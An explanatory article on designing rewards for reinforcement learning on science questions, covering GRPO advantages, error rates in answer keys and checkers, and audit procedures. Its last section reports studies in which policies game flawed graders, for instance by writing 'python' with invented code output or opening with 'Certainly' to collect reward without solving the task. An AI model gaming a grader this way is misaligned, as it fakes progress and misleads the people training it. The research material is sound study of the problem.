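# Designing rewards for open-ended science questions when the answer key and the grader can be wrong

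## The training task and why free-text science answers are hard to check

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts those probabilities. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers often follow this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked responses, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them.

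Reinforcement learning has worked very well for mathematics and programming, where a short program can grade the answers. Science answers are harder to grade because many questions call for an explanation or have an answer that people can phrase in dozens of ways, and the grader has to work from an answer key that may be incomplete or wrong. Training pushes the model toward whatever earns a high score, so the model can learn the wrong thing when the grading is wrong.

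### How a group of answers becomes an update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For each question, the trainer samples several complete responses, or rollouts, from the policy. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ, and some may be right while others are wrong. The grader gives each rollout a numerical reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer then changes the policy's parameters to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and repeats the process with new rollouts from the changed policy.

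"Better" needs a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method that most of the work on science questions now uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

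advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout and a negative one lowers it. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so when a response makes mistakes before reaching the right answer, training reinforces the mistakes too. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training clips the change that a single update can make to a token's probability and adds a penalty as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

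Take a group of four rollouts, one right and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The right rollout's advantage is therefore 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The other cases go the same way:

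| Right answers out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are therefore zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a general version of this in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one question points from the average wrong rollout toward the average right one, and its length is scaled by the group's standard deviation.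 That scale is largest when half the rollouts are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a question that the policy solves 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight are unanimous. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics collection, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

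Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious than subtracting the mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from feedback, points out that the division favors questions on which the rollouts mostly agree. In the table, a lone success among three failures gets a push of 1.73, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1.00. Some later variants drop the division, but this gives less weight to hard questions that the policy has only just begun to solve. The division can also amplify grading errors. If all four rollouts are wrong and the grader passes one by mistake, that wrong answer gets the largest positive push in the table.

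### Rewards that a program can compute

The GRPO formula can use rewards from any source. Developers previously got them from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to predict which response people would like. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, named the alternative "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It replaces the reward model with a function that takes the question and response and returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For grade-school word problems, the function extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer. The training set had roughly 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half instructions that a program could check had been followed. On the word problems, the team also tried adding a reward model's score to the check's result, but using the check alone worked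 better.

Mathematics and code suit this arrangement because a computer can check the answers. A mathematics problem can often end in one number or formula, and a program can usually decide whether two formulas are equal. A programming task comes with tests that a computer can run. Once someone has written the check, grading a million rollouts takes very little compute, and no human has to read them.

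*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made the method famous. Its model R1-Zero went straight from general pretraining to GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning, and used 16 rollouts per question. The rewards were based on rules. Answers to mathematics problems had to appear in a set format, such as inside a box, and a compiler ran code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

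The developers did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without the improvement the designer wanted. They later used reward models to train the full R1 model on general requests, which no rule could grade, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training with these models risked hacking. They list the lack of a reliable reward for tasks such as writing as an open problem with the approach.

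Free-text science answers are hard to check, so the usual approach has been to avoid them. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that both R1 and a later model, GLM-4.5, learned science largely from multiple-choice questions, where checking an answer only requires comparing a letter. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer the multiple-choice questions in popular benchmarks without seeing the question, presumably from clues in the options. That result is about testing, but a model rewarded for picking the right letter could learn the same shortcut during training, and even blind guessing among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time.

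### Some definitions, and where the easy cases end

Chen and colleagues built Dr. SCI, a training set of 1,006,701 science questions, and sorted the questions into two kinds. A verifiable question has a reference answer that a fixed rule can check, such as a number, a formula or an option letter. All other questions are open-ended. These are the majority, at about 545,000, even after the team removed the open-ended mathematics questions, which were mostly proofs.

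The reference answer is the answer stored with the question, and training treats it as correct even when it is wrong. Two kinds of grader can compare a response with it. A rule checker is a program that applies fixed rules, such as stripping spaces, converting units and testing whether the numbers agree. A model judge is a language model used to assess whether the response is satisfactory. Rule checkers can handle verifiable questions, but open-ended questions generally need a model judge.

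Either grader can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, give a simple example of a false negative. A program that compares text character by character may reject "0.5" when the answer key says "1/2", although the two are equal. They also point out that what counts as an error depends on what the designer wants to reward. If the designer wants sound reasoning but the grader checks only the final answer, then rewarding a correct answer reached by bad reasoning is also a false positive.

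In a group of four rollouts, a single false negative can remove a question's training signal. If only one rollout is right and the checker marks it wrong, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0. Nobody can tell from those rewards whether the question is too hard or its answer key is wrong. GRPO has no step for checking whether a reward is correct. Gupta and Joshi write that it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

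### One key, many right answers

A physics question from GPQA shows how a sound answer key can turn into a bad one. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to resist web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields, with more than half an hour and access to the open web, got 34% right. The physics question was very well vetted, since it belongs to GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, whose 198 items had each been answered correctly by two independent experts.

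Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would let an observer clearly tell the two levels apart? The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV), and the answer key gives 10⁻⁴ eV.

By the uncertainty principle, a short-lived state has no exact energy. Its energy is spread over a width of roughly ħ/2 divided by its lifetime, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. The width is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ eV for the first state and 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ eV for the second, which lasts ten times longer. The two levels can be distinguished only if the gap between them is much larger than these widths. Only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ eV, is large enough, at about 300 times the larger width. The other three are smaller than either width.

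Without the options, a question asking for a possible energy difference has many right answers. 10⁻⁴ eV is still right, but so are 10⁻⁵ eV, 10⁻³ eV and 1 eV, because the physics sets a minimum a little above 10⁻⁷ eV and no maximum that matters here. The key was complete only because 10⁻⁴ eV was the one acceptable value among the four options, and without the other three it is just one example from an unlimited range.

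Suppose a policy produces four rollouts, and compare the advantages from matching the key with those from a correct grading:

| Answer in the rollout | Reward from matching the key | Advantage | Correct reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ eV | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 10⁻³ eV | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 10⁻⁵ eV | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 10⁻⁸ eV | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

Key matching penalizes two correct answers exactly as much as the wrong one. The policy learns to prefer a particular number, though the question gives no reason to prefer it. If no rollout had happened to answer 10⁻⁴, the policy would have learned nothing.

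The reference answer has to change, because a looser tolerance doesn't fix the problem and a better grader doesn't help much. A tolerance of a factor of a thousand either way would accept 10⁻⁷ eV, which is wrong, and reject 1 eV, which is right. A model judge told to compare the response with "10⁻⁴ eV" should, if it follows its instructions, reject 10⁻³ eV, even though that is also right. Chen and colleagues, who use this question as their example when they convert GPQA Diamond to free text, store a criterion in such cases. Here, the criterion is that the difference must be significantly greater than 10⁻⁷ eV. This is much better, but the grader still has to decide whether 5 × 10⁻⁷ eV is "significantly" greater, and two physicists might disagree.

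Even the worked explanation behind the criterion needs checking. Chen and colleagues print the second lifetime as 10⁻¹¹ seconds, which must be a misprint because the width beside it, 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ eV, corresponds to a lifetime of 10⁻⁸ seconds. Anyone who recalculated the width from the printed lifetime would get 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ eV and set the floor a hundred times too high.

Automatic sorting can also send these questions to the wrong grader. Dr. SCI classifies a question as "verifiable" based on the form of its reference answer, and "10⁻⁴ eV" is a number. A free-text training question of this type would therefore pass as verifiable and go to a rule checker, which would consistently reject correct answers.

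### What can go wrong, and what a designer controls

The question, the reference answer and the checker can each fail. In the energy-level question without its options, the reference answer fails. Checkers fail on easier questions than that one. One verifiable question in Dr. SCI is what fraction of an object's rest-mass energy escapes as radiation when the object falls into a black hole. The reference answer is 1/12, so a checker that cannot convert percentages would reject "about 8.3%". According to the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, checkers reject correct answers in this way much more often in general science than in mathematics.

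The question itself can contain errors. An open-ended example from Dr. SCI asks for the "plesiomorphies" of archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles and birds, and for an account of the traits unique to them. A plesiomorphy is a trait that a group inherited from an earlier ancestor, so it is unlikely to be unique to the group. The question also has "pneumonic bones" instead of "pneumatic" (air-filled) ones, and the reference answer repeats both mistakes. The best response would correct the premise and therefore contradict the reference answer.

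A reward designer can choose which questions to keep and how to phrase them. The designer can have each response compared with one stored answer, a criterion, a weighted list of criteria, or nothing outside the model, and can use either a program or a language model to make the comparison. The designer can also choose how to combine the resulting verdicts into the single number that GRPO receives, and how often a stronger judge, kept out of training, re-grades the responses.

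## How often reference answers and checkers are wrong

Most of the evidence about wrong answer keys comes from test sets, and much of it comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 very hard questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to it, with a $500,000 prize pool to attract good questions, and reviewers with graduate degrees read the submissions. However, the reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

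The entry rule also let errors through. The organizers wanted questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong key passes that test easily because correct answers are marked wrong. They logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 met this test and went on to human review. Filtering for difficulty in this way can turn a modest error rate into a large one. For example, if 4% of the 70,000 had a wrong key (an invented figure) and the models were marked wrong on all of those, they would make up 2,800 of the 13,000, or about 22%.

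### Three audits of one exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, checked HLE's chemistry and biology answers in July 2025. It used one of its agents and some independent specialists to compare the answers to 321 text-only questions with published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the first figure as 29% and describes those answers as incorrect or misleading, which is a looser standard than "wrong".

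The exam's makers replied in a revision of their paper. Before release, they had run two audits of 300 questions each. They used the first to identify the kinds of question that tended to be bad, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar ones. In the second, on a new sample, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. The makers then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had proposed, and found disagreement on about 18%. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question.

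The two sides are therefore closer than 15% and 30% suggest, and much of the remaining gap depends on how many people have to be convinced. Phan and colleagues defend the stricter rule with cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. They add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions only ask for the most plausible option. These points are fair for an exam but much weaker for training data. The most plausible of five options is no longer a reliable reference answer once the options are removed, as the energy-level question showed.

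Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Two outside teams of specialists, most with master's degrees or doctorates, checked the questions, and in-house experts settled disputes. Leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the team took strong disagreement between models and humans as a reason to look again. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided.

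Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked explanation, which isn't used in scoring, so not every revision means the answer was wrong. The test scores give a rough estimate of the share of text-only questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on those questions and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the rise, the changed ones make up 9.95 / 38.0 = 26% of the total. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models.

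About a quarter of the questions got a new wording or a new answer, not counting the undecided ones. Some of the new wordings only fixed a formula's typesetting, so a quarter is too high an estimate of the share of wrong keys. The higher scores are weak evidence that the new answers are right, because the team used model outputs when it drafted the repairs.

Most of the faulty answers Zhai and colleagues found were wrong, not just vague or badly formatted. Errors made up around 70% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. One physics solution confused a material's band gap with the energy that binds an electron to the hole it leaves behind, and got a negative value for a quantity that has to be positive. But among the physics questions that failed the first check, the team could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers, and most of the rest stayed uncertain.

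### Physicists re-grade six physics tests

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited physics faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, and matched each problem to someone who worked in its subfield. These reviewers sorted models' apparent failures into three groups. A model error means the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. A grader error means the grader rejected a correct answer. A benchmark error means the question or key is defective, including when the question leaves out an assumption that the reader needs and cannot infer.

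To save time, the reviewers examined only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, seemed to fail on every attempt. The exceptions were two advanced tests, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, where they examined questions whether or not the model had passed them.

| Test | Questions | Examined | Flawed question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics part | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
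| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |

In the first four rows, the model seemed unable to answer 250 questions but was wrong on only 12 of them. Someone cleaning a dataset therefore has good reason to suspect the key when a strong model repeatedly fails a question.

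The paper's pooled figure of 194 benchmark errors among 308 error cases is a poor measure of how common bad questions are, because the model had already failed most of those cases. It is better to divide the number of flawed questions by the total in the "Questions" column. At least 86 of the 202 HLE physics questions (43%) were flawed, and the minimums for the other three tests in that group are between 13% and 26%. These are minimums because nobody checked the questions that the model passed. The flaws include unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys. For example, one CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions it used, and the two energies differ by a factor of four.

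CritPt's official answers are not public, so the reviewers worked out their own. Against those answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on the 56 questions they examined, before any were repaired. The published score on all 70 questions was 32%, but the model would have scored 66% even if it had failed the other 14. The official grader may be rejecting right answers, or the official key may differ from the reviewers' answers, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing the key.

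### What this says about training data

These percentages may not apply directly to a training set. HLE's difficulty filter concentrates errors, so an unfiltered collection could well have a lower error rate. But no panel of specialists reads a million questions one by one, so a collection the size of Dr. SCI could have a higher one.

The figures for training data that Gupta and Joshi collect come from mathematics and programming. About 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of human judgments on the steps of mathematical solutions. In a sample of questions paired with database queries, 62% had annotation errors. Neither number is much of a guide to error rates in free-text biology, so a team that wants a figure for its own science questions will have to measure it.

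### Rule checkers reject many right answers

A checker's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the precision and recall of three widely used rule checkers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, had models answer them, and asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the key. GPT-4o agreed closely with human judges on 1,000 of these verdicts. All three checkers had a precision above 99%. Recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on one of the harder sets. Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models, which solve questions with more complicated answers.

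Gupta and Joshi report that recall dropped to between 35% and 58% on WebInstruct-Verified, a general science set. The Hugging Face checker, one of the three, had a recall of 47%, so it rejected 53 of every 100 right answers. Units are one reason, since a rule has to treat 180 minutes and 3 hours as equal. The study counts an answer as right if it matches the key, so these figures don't include any errors in the keys.

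In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write four answers to each of over 250,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math training set. They kept 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected even though they were in the required format. Two other language models re-graded these, and an answer counted as right only if both passed it. By that test, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were right. The team read 200 of the 87,000 by hand and agreed with the models on 199.

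The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, not the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejected. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so the checker accepted at most about 774,000. If all of those were right, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 right answers, or 10%. The true rate is somewhat higher if many of the other answers were in the wrong format, but it is consistent with the recall that Huang and colleagues found in mathematics.

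Xu and colleagues also sorted the wrong rejections by cause. The most common was ordinary language in either the answer or the key, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Since wording is the most common cause even in mathematics, wrong rejections will probably be a bigger problem for questions with answers in prose.

Some checker errors come from bad settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. The strictest configuration accepted 54% of them and the most lenient accepted 95%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites. A team that reports only that it used "a standard rule checker" therefore tells readers very little about its reward.

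### Why programs tend to reject and models tend to accept

A rule checker accepts an answer only when one of its rules shows that the answer equals the key. False positives are rare because a wrong answer is unlikely to pass a sensible equality test by accident, but the checker can easily reject a right answer written in a form that the programmer did not foresee.

A model judge has no such default. It predicts a verdict, and it can accept a wrong answer that resembles the key or sounds like competent reasoning. Some judges accept a response that consists of a single colon. Gupta and Joshi compared a rule checker with a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model judge rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

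The limited evidence from the physics audit fits this pattern. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use rule-based graders, and most of their apparent failures were correct answers that the grader had rejected. On one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave no credit. UGPhysics supplements its rules with a language model, and only three of its 22 cases were grader errors. However, the reviewers looked only at rejected answers, so they could not have found a false positive.

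The data of Huang and colleagues contain one of many exceptions. They gave model judges only the answers that a rule checker had already rejected. About 17 in 100 of these were right, an estimate based on how a random guesser scored. A small general-purpose judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.59. Out of 100 such answers, it would pass about 10 of the 17 right ones and about 3 of the 83 wrong ones, so most of its errors are rejections of right answers. Its precision looks poor because wrong answers far outnumber right ones in this set.

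Gupta and Joshi list other examples. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Rules can also accept wrong answers. One checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, which is consistent with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. Rules can also accept wrong answers when they test a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a faulty program may happen to pass its unit tests.

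They conclude that whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it, and this seems right. It is reasonable to guess at first that an unfamiliar checker will tend to reject correct answers if it uses rules and accept wrong ones if it uses a model, but the guess doesn't replace trying the checker on some answers. The guess matters because the two kinds of error harm training differently.

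### How to audit a dataset

The audits above suggest a procedure that a small team could carry out with a few hundred questions.

The first step is to draw the sample at random within groups defined by subject and difficulty. The policy's success rate is a convenient measure of difficulty, with separate groups for questions it never solves, sometimes solves and always solves. The physics results suggest that the "never" group will hold many of the bad keys, so it is worth sampling heavily. The estimate then has to weight each group by its share of the dataset. Suppose the policy never solves 20% of the dataset, and the experts check 100 questions from that part and 100 from the rest. They find 40 bad keys in the first hundred and 5 in the second. The estimate for the dataset is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%, while pooling the 200 questions without weights would give 22.5%.

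Next, two experts should solve each question without seeing the reference answer, because someone who has seen it tends to look for reasons why it is right. They should write down their answer and any assumption they had to add before they see the key. This takes far longer than five minutes for a hard question, and the budget has to allow for that. The team should also decide in advance whether one dissent counts as an error, since on HLE that choice moved the estimated error rate from 18% to 25%.

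The same experts can then grade some of the policy's rollouts without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample should include both rollouts that the checker accepted and ones that it rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 40% of rollouts, and the experts find that 98% of the accepted ones and 30% of the rejected ones are right. Out of 100 rollouts, the checker accepts 39.2 right answers and rejects 18 others, so its recall is 39.2 / 57.2, or 69%. Recall can fall when the policy gets stronger, so the team should repeat this grading during training.

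A third expert settles each disagreement and gives it a label:

| What the experts find | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The question lacks an assumption or contradicts itself | An energy that depends on an unstated convention | Flawed question |
| The key is wrong | A negative value for a positive quantity | Wrong key |
| The key is one of several right answers | 10⁻⁴ eV, without the other options | Incomplete key |
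| The key is right, but the checker rejects an equal answer | P/(3√6) for √6P/18 | False negative |
| The key is right, but the checker accepts a wrong answer | 10,001 for 10,000 | False positive |
| The key and the checker are both right | The policy made a mistake | Model error |
| The experts cannot agree | A finding that the literature disputes | Undecided |

A case may need two labels because the reference answer and the checker can both be wrong. Undecided cases should be reported as a separate category. Counting them all as sound, then all as errors, gives a lower and an upper estimate of the error rate.

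Finally, the team has to report how precise the result is. If a simple random sample of 200 questions has 30 errors, the estimated error rate is 15%. The textbook standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.025, and 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.1% to 19.9%. The Wilson interval, which behaves better for small samples and low rates, runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. In a dataset of a million questions, that is a range of 107,000 to 206,000 bad keys.

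The width of the interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size. Halving the width takes about four times as many questions. Results for single subjects are much rougher because each has fewer questions. If the 200 questions cover eight subjects equally, each subject has 25, and four errors among 25 give a Wilson interval of 6% to 35%. A sample like that can show that a dataset has a problem, but it usually can't show that the dataset has more errors in chemistry than in physics.

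## What wrong rewards do to training

An audit measures a checker's two error rates. If the errors are random, a short calculation from those rates predicts whether training will work and how fast. But the prediction can be badly wrong if the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### One number for a noisy checker

Write r* for the reward that a perfect grader would give, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r for the reward that the real checker gives. Let a be the checker's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and b its false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). A wrong answer then earns a on average, and a right answer earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

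expected r = a + J × r*, where J = 1 − a − b

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often has a negative J.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. If a share c of the rollouts is right, the mean is a + J × c on average, and the subtraction gives

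(a + J × r*) − (a + J × c) = J × (r* − c)

The constant a drops out because it adds the same amount to every rollout's reward, so it doesn't favor any of them. The remaining signal is the one a perfect grader would give, multiplied by J.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a right rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the checker actually gives. This holds on average in large groups. For the two checkers that Gupta and Joshi compared on MATH-500, and a policy that gets a question right 25% of the time, the numbers are:

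| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Rollouts passed | Advantage gap, J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 0% | 0% | 1 | 25% | 2.31 |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 22% | 2.15 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 46% | 1.01 |

The judge loses more than half of the signal, while the rule checker loses very little. The difference grows on hard questions. If the policy is right only 5% of the time, the gap is 4.33 for the rule checker and 1.05 for the judge, because 88% of the rollouts the judge passes are wrong.

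### The forecast for random errors

Rad and colleagues use the advantage gap to work out how the policy changes during training. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Apart from J and the minus sign, everything on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is below zero, p rises toward 1 and the policy loses what it had learned. When J is positive, a smaller value slows training but doesn't change where it ends up. The paper estimates that a checker with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

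They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems with unit tests. They set J by flipping test results at random, and trained the model five times at each setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. Training raised this to 20.8% with unflipped rewards and 18.6% at J = 0.7. At J = 0 it ended at 13.4%, close to where it started, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

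Two of the settings had the same J of 0.3. A checker that rejected 70% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones led to 16.0%, while one that accepted 70% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones led to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the end of training, but that formula favors the checker without false negatives, which did worse. The early part of training explains the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, J/σ is more than twice as large for the checker that makes only false negatives. (Groups of eight, which the experiment used, reduce this lead, because a checker that rejects so many right answers leaves most groups unanimous.)

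The forecast needs several assumptions. The most important is that the checker errs independently on each rollout, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. The updates must also be small, the rollouts must come from the current policy, and there must be no penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy. With such a penalty, training settles at a compromise between raising the reward and staying close to the earlier copy. A smaller J makes that compromise worse, so random errors lower the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

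The experiment supports the claim about direction much better than the claim that noisy and clean training end in the same place. It stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where those runs would have ended.

### Errors that the policy can learn

Real checkers consistently reject a particular format or accept a particular kind of bluff. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on something in the question or the response. A policy can learn to cause a systematic error, unlike a random one, for example by using a word that the checker rewards.

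Their experiment used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker exists. They could therefore corrupt the reward in a known way and still follow the true accuracy. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the sums right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%. Afterwards they scored as follows:

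| Error added to the exact checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
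| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points, though OLMo dropped 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. The systematic false negative had almost no effect because the models stopped using the formatting mark that triggered it. The systematic false positives did far more damage.

The last three checkers never reject a right answer, so b is zero and J = 1 − a cannot fall below zero. Accuracy fell almost to zero with "python", although by the formula it should never have dropped. The formula treats all wrong answers alike, but here a wrong answer earns 1 if it contains the keyword and 0 otherwise. A policy can therefore get full marks by writing "python", which is easier than doing the sum.

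When the keyword was "python", the models began writing code they could not run and making up its output, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. When the keyword was "Certainly", they opened with the word and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Once nearly every response contained "Certainly", nearly every reward was 1, the advantages were zero, and accuracy stopped improving. The 10% tolerance led to a similar plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer.

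Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that rollouts containing the trigger would get from the exact checker, so it is positive if those rollouts tend to be better than the rest. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
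|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

If a checker rewards a common phrase that tends to appear in bad answers, training collapses. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt. A rare phrase of this kind dies out before the policy learns to exploit it. Rewarded phrases that tend to appear in good answers spread even if they start out rare, and they cause training to plateau. Before training, the "reason step by" checker accepts only about one wrong answer in seven, for a J of about 0.86, yet it does far more harm than a checker that accepts half of wrong answers at random, which has a J of 0.5.

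A checker that accepts a smaller range of wrong answers can also do more harm to training. When the team halved the zone of tolerance, so that the checker accepted near misses only above or only below the true value, the models did worse than with the full zone, especially OLMo. Rewarding near misses on one side probably teaches the model to overshoot or undershoot.

Whether a loophole matters also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that loophole didn't harm it. When the "python" checker gave the reward only half the time, the base models didn't exploit the loophole either. At 80%, training slowed a lot but didn't fully collapse.

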